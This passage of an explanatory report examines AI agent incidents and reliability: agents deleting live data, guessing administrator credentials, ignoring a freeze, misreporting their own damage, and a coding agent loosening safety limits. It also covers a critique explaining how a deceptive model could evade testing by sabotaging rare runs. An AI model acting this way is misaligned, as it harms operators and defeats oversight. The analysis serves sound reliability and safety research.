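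The agents never found the credential in the task designed to test for this. Instead, they guessed at administrator identities in 127 of 288 trials, and the databases refused every guess. These models are much weaker than the one at PocketOS, so the rates are weak evidence about current commercial agents. But the behaviour is similar, and it means a list of an agent's official permissions can understate ρ, the largest loss that one decision can cause. If an engineer has left a password for the protective relays in an old script, the grid company should assume that the agent can operate the relays.

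### Random slips, and the trouble with explanations

Clear cases of random slips are harder to find. The best candidates are two incidents from August 2026, both reported by Tom's Hardware. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup, deleted it and apologised for a "typo". *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a deletion caused by a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things.

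A third case is too vague to classify. The law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus, according to *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (Tom's Hardware). He later recovered the files through Dropbox. Claude blamed its own carelessness, which could mean a mistyped command or a misunderstood request.

Slips may also be more common than they appear, because much of the evidence about why these agents acted comes from the agents themselves. A language model asked to explain a command will usually give a plausible reason, whether or not that reason influenced the command. It might say "I assumed it was staging" even if the real cause was a slip, and a random error could then be recorded as a mistaken belief.

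Agents' reports can also be wrong, as Lemkin found. In at least 20 per cent of the trials by Kaya and colleagues that ended in damage, the agent left no usable account of the damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before it could report. In at least 4 per cent of the reports that agents did write, they missed or denied the damaging change. An operator investigating an accident should therefore start from the command log and treat the agent's apology as weak evidence.

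### The Swedish television season

In October 2026, unnamed sources told the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that AI had deleted an entire edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, reported that the production company had allegedly given an AI agent access to the server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed the same day.

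TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed human error and a failed backup. She said no AI agent had acted independently, but Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, thought this did not rule out all AI involvement. Five days later Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that a TV4 investigation had found that a person deleted the show and no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, so the producers are recutting the season for 2027.

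TV4 may prefer one explanation to another, but its named director and its investigation are stronger evidence than anonymous sources who identified no agent, task or command. The case should not count as an AI failure, though it is a reminder that a person with the same access as an AI agent can do the same damage.

### Sorting the cases

| Case | Best fit | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Mistaken belief | The agent also ignored a freeze, which a belief about the data doesn't explain |
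| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Mistaken belief | A stale list could have misled a person too |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Badly chosen subtask | The agent also guessed wrongly that the deletion would affect only staging |
| Live database used as scratch space, July 2026 | Mistaken belief | Pasting in the wrong address would be a slip |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Mistaken belief | The only witness is the developer |
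| Two home directories, August 2026 | Random slip | The first agent may have misunderstood what the directory was |
| Lecture notes, November 2026 | Unclear | The agent's explanation fits a slip or a misunderstanding |
| Swedish television season, October 2026 | Human error | Unnamed sources said otherwise |

Sorted this way, a minority of the known cases are incoherent failures in the strict sense. Most result from mistaken beliefs, which serve no lasting goal of the agent's but might well recur. None shows an agent with an aim that outlasted its job. These incidents therefore don't support the long-plan claim as an account of how agents cause damage, but they don't show that agents fail at random either.

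When an operator runs several copies of an agent, two copies will rarely make the same random slip on the same day. But copies that read the same outdated network diagram may all open the wrong breaker, which would be a common-mode failure.

### How large the losses were

None of these incidents was a catastrophe at any of the four levels, from the ruin of a firm to the loss of human control. PocketOS probably suffered most, but it survived. On the Saturday after the deletion, rental firms that used PocketOS had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories and emails. The July case involved a personal project, and Lemkin and Baude got their data back.

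None of the recorded errors affected a power grid, a water system or any other physical infrastructure. That is weak evidence of how agents would perform there, because all the errors involved computer files or databases, mostly in programming jobs, and the agents were not connected to physical infrastructure.

Kaya and colleagues observe that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, the data survived each time in a layer that the agent could not reach. This also kept the outcomes mild, but the same protection would not carry over to a power grid. People can easily copy data and keep the copy somewhere else, but they can't do that with a large transformer, let alone with a crew working on a line.

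The PocketOS incident had four of the five features that make a single action dangerous. The key carried full authority, the command took effect within seconds, many small businesses depended on the data, and nothing checked the request. The fifth feature, irreversibility, turned out to be absent, but for more than a day Railway could not tell Crane whether the damage could be undone.

### Who reports these cases, and why

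People choose which accidents to publish. An angry founder's post or a screenshot of an agent apologizing can reach a huge audience. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week. A company that restores its database from a backup has little reason to mention the accident, and one that has permanently lost its customers' records may have strong reasons not to. The programmer Herb Sutter regularly hears from people across companies and industries about agents that unexpectedly deleted live data (Sutter, in *Poll*), which suggests that many cases never become public.

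Public incident databases do not solve this, because they mostly collect what the press has already reported. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page qualifies its claims about Replit with "reportedly", and the OECD's summary of PocketOS is labeled as AI-generated.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker, but nobody has published a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, so the rate of such harm is unknown. If the cases came from 10 million runs, the rate would be about one in 53,000, and if they came from 10 billion, about one in 53 million. An operator could reasonably accept the second rate for some jobs and reject the first.

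The same gap makes it impossible to compare suppliers. Claude was the model in most of the 2026 cases, but that could simply be because many programmers use it.

Many of the sources also have something to sell or defend. Cyera sells a product for guarding against agents. Railway's account of PocketOS also promotes its own tools for AI agents, and Crane had already contacted lawyers when he blamed Railway and Cursor. Kaya and colleagues make a database tool, but they registered their hypotheses in advance, published their trial records, and reported that four of their seven hypotheses failed. Where PocketOS and Railway agree despite their opposing interests, as they do about the command and the eventual recovery, their accounts are about as reliable as this kind of evidence can be.

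## Measuring whether AI failures are random or systematic

Researchers can test whether a model's errors are random by giving it the same task many times and checking whether it fails the same way each time. The main attempt to do this grew out of the "hot mess" hypothesis, which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, published in 2023. The hypothesis is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Arguments about AI takeover often assume that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal consistently. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because people seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they have inconsistent goals and keep undermining themselves.

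Sohl-Dickstein first tested the hypothesis with a small survey, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes alongside its own experiments. Four people listed 60 entities in all, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and organisations. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single consistent set of goals could explain what the entity does. He didn't tell either group the hypothesis. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This was true of living creatures, AI models and organisations taken separately.

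The survey measured impressions, and respondents disagreed a good deal about coherence. Simple things may also look coherent only because they can do little. The rankings were a poor guide to danger, since an ant may seem more single-minded than a person but can do far less damage.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues replaced the impressions with a measurement. They ran the same model many times on the same task and compared the results with a known right answer. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average result and the right answer, and *variance* is how much the individual results scatter around that average. Together they make up the error:

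Error = Bias² + Variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means the mistakes are entirely inconsistent and the average result is right.

For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored each automated test of the model's code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose the grid agent attempts the same script 30 times, and engineers run three tests on each version.

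| Test | Runs passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copes with a missing sensor reading | 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Keeps two lines with similar names apart | 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Reports voltages in the right units | 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Total | | 1.60 | 1.26 | 0.34 | 21% |

In the first row, the average score is 0.9, so the bias is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. The error is 0.10 because 3 runs in 30 failed, and subtracting the squared bias leaves a variance of 0.09. The overall figure is total variance divided by total error (0.34/1.60), so the tests that fail most often count most.

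The last column matches the pass rate in every row because of how error-incoherence is calculated. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence is *p*. A rare failure on a pass/fail test therefore always has high error-incoherence, whatever causes it.

Multiple-choice questions need a slightly different calculation, because the leading models in the study gave a probability for each option. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, between two sets of probabilities:

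Expected error = *D*(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + average of *D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*)

Here *y* is the right answer, *f* is the set of probabilities from one run, and *f̄* is a kind of average over all the runs. The first term corresponds to bias² and the second to variance. Calculations with ordinary squared error gave similar results.

### The experiments

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba that come in several sizes. They collected at least 30 answers per question. The tasks were of five kinds:

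- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on general knowledge.
- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real faults in open-source software. The researchers ran 500 tasks 30 times each.
- Model-written safety questions, which ask, for example, how a model would respond to being disconnected. Some had fixed options. For the open-ended ones, which have no single right answer, the researchers measured only how much the answers varied.
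- A synthetic optimiser. The researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, then let each network run on its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

The clearest result was that, in all these settings, error-incoherence (or variance alone, for the open-ended questions) generally rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, because models think for longer about hard questions. So the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer answers had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

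Telling a model to think for longer had a different effect from the model doing so on its own. Larger reasoning budgets improved performance and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chance to go back and correct itself, but they couldn't confirm it.

The results on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent, while on the hardest questions they became somewhat less consistent, though that trend was noisy. The Gemma3 family showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama3 did not. In the synthetic task, larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go before they could reliably get there. (The networks ran without random sampling in this task, so the variance came from different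 starting points. A second run from the same point would have ended in the same place.)

Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" in their online summary, which seems fair. The experiments give little reason to expect larger models to make only consistent errors, but they don't establish the hot mess hypothesis either.

### What later studies found

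The researchers did this work in the summer of 2025, and the models they tested are now well behind the best. Nobody seems to have published the same measurements on newer models. Several 2026 studies of related questions reached conflicting conclusions.

Two of the studies found mostly systematic errors. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about mortgage applications, using different documents for each version of a question. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got one version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get a second version wrong as when it had got the first one right. The ratio for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 6.8. The researchers concluded that the overwhelming majority of errors came from false beliefs rather than chance.

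That conclusion is too strong, because a mixture of easy and hard questions would also raise the ratio. For example, a model might have a 1 per cent chance of error on each of four-fifths of the questions, and guess on the rest with a 50 per cent chance of error. Its ratio would be about 7, slightly higher than GPT-5.5's, even though it has no false beliefs.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three small models huge numbers of simple maths problems that differed only in their names and numbers. In three examples, one for each model, a single value accounted for 81 to 86 per cent of the failures. One model kept going wrong when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. These results show that systematic errors exist and can go unnoticed in a tiny part of the input space. But Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when the majority vote over repeated runs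 was wrong, which excludes many random slips, so random errors could still be common when a model answers only once.

Studies of agents, by contrast, have found some evidence that failures are random. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes many failures on long tasks to random sampling, which could lead a model away from a workable approach in one run even though it succeeded in another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that even leading models had only modestly consistent outcomes between runs.

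*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models on 50 software tasks, with five runs of each. Llama's runs were shorter than Claude's or Gemini's but varied more, so the models with the longest runs were not the most variable. This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, whose main result is about longer and shorter runs of the same model.

These findings may be more compatible than they seem. The mortgage and maths questions needed a single answer, while the agents had to take many actions, and Hägele and colleagues found that errors were more consistent when models reasoned briefly. If errors become less consistent on longer tasks, the grid agent might misread a particular diagram the same way every time but go wrong unpredictably during a long repair job.

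The harm from inconsistency also depends on what varies. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents given identical instructions usually chose the same tools in the same order, scoring 0.87 for consistency, but varied more in the details they passed to those tools, scoring 0.69. The variation in details had no significant effect on success in that study, but it could be fatal in a control room if an agent consistently chose the "close breaker" tool but varied which breaker it closed.

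### Objections to the measure

The name "incoherence" has caused much of the confusion. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue anything effectively, but the measure covers only whether errors repeat from run to run. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an online critique, accuses the researchers of switching between the two meanings. The researchers accepted part of this, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They settled on "error-incoherence", although the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still uses "incoherence" alone.

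If a glitch sets off sustained pursuit of a goal in one run out of 30, as with the misread work order, the agent has high error-incoherence even though it acts coherently throughout that run. Error-incoherence is therefore a poor test of the execution coherence that a long takeover plan would need.

The critique also points out that error-incoherence doesn't measure the size of the error. In its example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, so almost all of its error is variance, but the total error is tiny. A model with a thousand times as much of both would have the same error-incoherence and could be useless. Hägele and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to separate the kind of error from its frequency, but someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know both.

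The disagreement about hidden goals is harder to resolve. According to the critique, the paper more or less assumes away deceptive models, which behave well until they have a chance to pursue their own aims. One of the researchers replied that such a model would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. That is right if the test gives the model a reason to act on those aims. A deceptive model that behaves well throughout the test would show no such bias, and its few errors might well be unintended and random.

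A deceptive model could also look random if it sabotaged only occasional runs to avoid attention. At a rate of one run in a thousand, its error-incoherence on a pass/fail test would be 99.9 per cent, the same as for a model that failed by accident at that rate. A commenter on the critique noted that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, so a perfect player could score as highly incoherent.

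Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with well-defined targets, which limits what it can show about hidden or open-ended goals. They also think their tasks involved little *reward misspecification*, where developers train a system towards the wrong target, as with the utility's coding agent that loosened safety limits to reduce outages. Such errors would probably be consistent, and the researchers worry that these errors could become the dominant kind as models improve, because more capable models would be better at pursuing the wrong target.

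They also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistent errors. A language model is a *dynamical system*, meaning that each step depends on the state left by the previous one. Among all possible dynamical systems, those that steadily optimise one thing are vanishingly rare. The critique replies that systems able to write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, yet developers built them by training for it, and are now training hard for success on long tasks. One of the researchers responded that this training reduces total error without favouring either the inconsistent or the systematic kind. That may be true, but then the rarity argument is little evidence of what training will produce, and the case for inconsistent errors has to rest on the experiments.

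Even the result on length has another possible explanation. In a multiple-choice question, a short chain of reasoning may be able to support only one or two of the options, while a longer chain can plausibly support any of them. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Splitting each question's answers into halves doesn't rule this out.

More mistakes don't automatically mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. If a model's pass rate on a test drops from 80 to 40 per cent, error-incoherence also drops from 80 to 40 per cent. This answers the simpler objection that the result is trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are random.

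### Different faults under one number

Failures that vary between runs can have different causes. In one proposed breakdown, an agent may lose track of something it read earlier, never look for the information it needed, or have the information and judge it badly. The grid agent could energise a crew's line because it read the crew's notice at the start of a long job and lost track of it 200 steps later, because it never checked for a notice, or because it took the notice into account but wrongly decided that the crew had finished.

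All three would add to the same variance if they happened only in some runs, but they need different fixes. Repeating the notice just before the command would help with the first and do little for the third. The proposal predicts that lost information causes most of the extra variance in long runs, but this has not been tested. Researchers could test it by restoring the lost information just before the mistake and checking whether the model still makes it.

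### Frequency and damage

Error-incoherence also gives the same weight to a trivial mistake and a disastrous one. In the table above, 21 per cent of the grid agent's error came from variance. Suppose that confusing the two lines costs $1 million each time, and every other mistake costs $1,000. Weighted by cost, about 50 per cent of the error comes from variance, although the agent's behaviour is the same.

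The difference could be much larger in practice. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* scores the severity of harm separately from consistency, partly because an agent can be inconsistent in harmless ways, or fail rarely but do great damage. Most of the violations it recorded were of low to moderate severity.

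Weighting by loss would still give only an average, while ρ, the largest loss that one decision can cause, depends on the worst action. That action will usually not appear in 30 runs. If the grid agent sends a disastrous command in one run out of 10,000, the chance of seeing it in 30 runs is only 0.3 per cent. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 samples gave stable averages over a whole set of questions, but they note that taking more samples of a single question keeps producing rarer answers.

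### Why averaging can't undo an action

An apparent advantage of high variance is that averaging can reduce it. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of answers in a group, and the bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, the error is 0.20. Averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error to 0.05, so error-incoherence falls from 80 to 20 per cent.

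Averaging works for quiz questions because a wrong answer does nothing until someone uses it, but a switching command takes effect at once. If the grid agent energises the wrong line, it doesn't help the crew that 15 other runs would have chosen the right one. The company also can't run the whole job 16 times and combine the results, because each run would have to start from the same grid state, which the first run has already changed. Hägele and colleagues accept that this makes averaging impractical for agents that act in the world.

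The company can have the agent draft each command several times and compare the drafts before sending anything. If each draft had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, two or more out of three would be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Comparing three drafts would therefore remove most random slips, but it would take three times the computation. It would not prevent a common-mode failure, such as one caused by an out-of-date network diagram, just as voting did not remove the systematic errors in the maths problems.

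### What this means for the dispute

The experiments modestly support the long-plan side. When 2025 models failed at long tasks, they often failed differently each time, which isn't what one would expect from a system steadily pursuing its own goal. This suggests that such pursuit was uncommon in those tests, but doesn't show that it can't occur.

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents, and they don't conclude that inconsistent failures are safe. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. This is the kind of catastrophe the single-action side describes, since the system never planned it. The experiments are evidence about how common inconsistent failures are compared with consistent ones, but whether one such failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe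 depends on the plant.

The method is still useful to a grid company after an accident or a near miss. Its engineers can recreate the situation in a simulator and run the agent 30 times. If the agent opens the wrong breaker in 25 of the runs, they should look for a cause they can fix, such as the diagram, and assume that every other copy of the agent will do the same. If it does so once or not at all, the original failure was probably a random slip, and correcting the diagram won't prevent the next one.

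## Estimating the chance of a rare catastrophic action

Running an agent 30 times in a simulator can help engineers explain an accident, but 30 runs are too few to estimate reliably how often such accidents will happen. Even if only one command in a million is disastrous, a company that runs the agent for a few years will probably see one.

### From one action to many

Let *p* be the chance that a single action is catastrophic. If the agent takes *N* actions, each with the same *p* and independent of the others, the chance that all of them are safe is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one catastrophic action is therefore

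1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose *p* is one in a million and the agent takes a million actions a day. Then (1 − *p*)^*N* is about 0.37, so the chance of at least one catastrophic action is about 63 per cent each day. The average is one catastrophic action a day, but some days have none and others have several. Over a week the chance of at least one rises to 99.9 per cent. When *pN* is well below 1, the chance is roughly *pN*, so halving either *p* or *N* roughly halves the risk.

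The chance of completing a long plan has a similar formula, (1 − *e*)^*n*. One wrong action is enough to cause an accident, but a harmful plan succeeds only if every step goes right, so unreliability makes it less likely to succeed. If the million actions formed one plan, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining it, the plan would succeed only 37 per cent of the time.

The grid agent sends 10,000 commands a day, or 3.65 million a year.

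| Chance that a command is catastrophic (*p*) | Chance of a catastrophe in 1 year | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 97% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 31% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 4% | 52% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.4% | 7% |

To keep the risk below 1 per cent over 20 years, the company would need *p* to be below about one in seven billion.

### What *p* should count

An agent's raw error rate is much higher than *p*, which should count only actions that are wrong, destructive and unchecked. Suppose one command in 100 is wrong, one wrong command in 1,000 would be destructive, and an automatic check misses one destructive command in 100. Then

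*p* = 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million.

Using the raw error rate would overstate *p* by a factor of 100,000 and make a catastrophe look practically certain on the first day, when the real chance is 31 per cent a year.

The company could also easily underestimate *p*. The last factor has to be the share of *destructive* wrong commands that the check misses, which may be much higher than its miss rate for all wrong commands. If the agent and the check rely on the same outdated network diagram, the check will approve the commands that are wrong because of the diagram. If it missed every destructive wrong command, *p* would be one in 100,000, and the company could expect a disaster every ten days.

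### What testing can establish

Suppose the company tests the agent *n* times and sees no catastrophic failure. The true *p* could still be above zero, because a slightly unsafe agent can have a clean record by luck. The usual approach is to find the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the answer is roughly *p* = 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 clean trials, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 1 per cent. To say with the same confidence that *p* is below one in a billion, it needs about three billion clean trials, which would take the grid agent more than 800 years of normal work.

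A clean operating record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Ten years without a disaster, or 36.5 million commands, would show only that *p* is probably below one in 12 million. If *p* were that high, the chance of a disaster in the following year would still be 26 per cent. The company may have good reasons beyond its record to think the risk is lower, such as interlocks that physically prevent certain commands.

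Simulators can speed this up. A thousand of them, each handling 10,000 commands a day, would run three billion in 300 days. But the simulated work has to include the storms, mislabelled equipment and badly written orders that the agent will meet in practice, and each result has to be judged correctly. The trials also need to be independent, so 200 commands from the same job don't count as 200 trials. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through, the company has to start counting again.

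Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered programs for jobs such as flying aircraft and controlling nuclear reactors. The strictest requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for a single failure would be 114 years.

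They also asked whether engineers could shorten the wait by fixing each bug as they found it and projecting the improvement forward. In one program, fixing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The exception was systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives one input a day needs only about 16 months of testing, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. An AI system that drew up a monthly maintenance plan might benefit, although a language model takes much longer than a tenth of a second to write a plan, and somebody would have to check each one. The grid agent sends about seven commands a minute, so it gains much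 less.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers would have to accept a lower standard of reliability or give up on proving reliability by experiment, and found neither option appealing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety level, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

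### Estimating failures without waiting for them

Researchers have since looked for ways to estimate how often a language model will produce a rare output without waiting for it to appear. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods on tiny models with one, two or four layers. They gave the models random strings, such as hexadecimal digits or jumbled English words, and estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

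The best methods used *importance sampling*, which means generating inputs likely to cause the rare output and then correcting the estimate for how much more often those inputs appear in testing than in normal use. Suppose one work order in 100 million would make the grid agent fail, and engineers build a generator that produces a failing order one time in 100. If the generator favours all failing orders equally, the engineers count each failure as a millionth of a failure, and a few thousand tests give a reasonable estimate.

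This method requires finding failing inputs first, which is a weakness. If the generator never produces a whole class of them, the estimate will probably be too low. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. We can estimate the probability of a chosen code by treating the output as random, even though finding an input that produces it is infeasible.

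They therefore also tried estimating the probability from the model's internal activity. One method split each recorded pattern of activity into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, turning 65,536 real patterns into more than four billion artificial ones. This did better than plain random sampling but worse than importance sampling. All the experiments used single tokens and artificial inputs, so they are far from the case of an agent that reads a real work order and writes a sequence of commands.

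Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same tiny models and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero, while the recombining method tended to overestimate it. Their own method, adapted from *multilevel splitting*, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be the last of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of occurring once the previous stage has. This method's estimates were less biased but more scattered, and a few were much too low. A company mainly afraid of missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the recombining method because it tends to overestimate.

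Other successors have extended this work. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that needs no samples, but it applies to untrained networks with random weights. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues adapted methods from statistical physics to whole passages of text. They studied how often a small model trained on children's stories wrote something very hard to read.

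The method closest to practical use comes from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). It alters a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and reweights them to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer to the same question. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, which is still 100,000 times higher than one in a billion. It also requires access to the model's weights, which companies renting a commercial model usually don't have.

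A developer may also want to know how risk will grow after release, when a model receives far more queries than anyone could test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a given bad output. A few queries in any large set are much riskier than the rest. If *q* is the highest elicitation probability expected among *n* queries, −log(−log *q*) rises roughly in a straight line with log *n*. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to larger values of *n*.

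They tried this on Anthropic's models of the time, mostly with requests for instructions on how to make dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was especially risky, because many small chances add up.

This result is useful, but a factor of ten is the difference between a 4 and a 31 per cent chance of disaster in the grid agent's first year. The forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. They were also based on the assumptions that people would send the same kinds of queries after release and that adversaries would not adapt to the model.

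An operator without access to the weights can use a cruder version of splitting by measuring the factors of *p* separately. Engineers can measure how often the agent is wrong in ordinary work and estimate what share of its mistakes would be destructive. They can test the check by feeding it destructive commands in a simulator. If it catches 300 out of 300, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1 per cent. Measuring the factors separately takes thousands of trials, while testing the whole system directly would take tens of millions. But the planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, because the check will look better than it is if engineers plant only obvious mistakes.

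### Copies that fail together

The formula for *N* actions assumes that failures are independent. This may not be true for copies of the same model because they have the same flaws.

Suppose 100 grid companies run copies of the same agent, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a regional blackout in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one blackout is 9.5 per cent, and the chance that all 100 regions lose power is practically zero. Now suppose the copies all fail on the same input, such as a faulty update to a shared equipment catalogue. The chance of any blackout falls to 0.1 per cent, but a blackout would affect all 100 regions at once. The expected number of blackouts is the same in both cases, so you couldn't tell them apart from the supplier's average failure rate. A hundred blackouts at once would be far worse than a hundred spread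 over centuries, because no region could draw power or repair crews from its neighbours.

Common-mode failure also weakens safeguards that depend on several systems agreeing. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program that vote on each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. If they always fail on the same inputs, voting leaves the failure rate at one in a million.

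Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other experiments confirmed the result. Copies of one language model have much more in common than programs written by different people, so a company that checks an agent's commands with the agent's own model should expect to miss some of the agent's systematic errors. A model from another supplier may be a better choice, but its errors may still not be independent of the agent's, since the two models may have learned from much of the same text.

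Such a dependence can be nearly impossible to discover by testing. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. An engineer who assumes independence would expect two versions to fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineer would think the assumption had held.

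### Attackers who search for the failing input

An estimate of *p* also depends on which inputs the agent receives. Suppose one possible work order in a billion always makes the grid agent energise the wrong line. In ordinary use, *p* is one in a billion. An attacker who finds that order and can get it into the system raises *p* to 1. Three billion clean trials with ordinary orders would give no protection, because the attacker doesn't choose orders at random. An attacker can also use an input that works only occasionally. If a message succeeds one time in 1,000, sending it 1,000 times gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

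An attacker can also choose when to act, such as during a storm. If many companies use the same agent, the attacker can deliberately cause a common-mode failure by sending the same input to all of them.

Random errors would almost never complete a five-step plan if each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. But an attacker can retry each step until it works, which takes about 5,000 attempts on average for the whole plan. The agent still has no goal and may behave sensibly in nearly all of those attempts. The attacker supplies the coherence the agent lacks by remembering which steps are finished and choosing what to try next.

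This calculation assumes that failed attempts don't undo the earlier steps or alert anybody. A company that investigated the first few hundred strange messages would probably stop the attack. Some attackers also lack the necessary access, and the difficulty of a takeover depends on much more than fooling one agent. Those who think a catastrophe requires a long plan can fairly say that this case still involves sustained goal pursuit, by a person. But the grid company can't rely on evidence that the agent has no goals of its own to judge whether someone else could use it to carry out a plan.

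### Redwood's attempt to find the failures first

Developers can use adversarial training to find failing inputs before attackers do. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how reliable this could make a system. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. The system read three sentences of fan fiction and added a fourth, which was never supposed to introduce an injury to a character.

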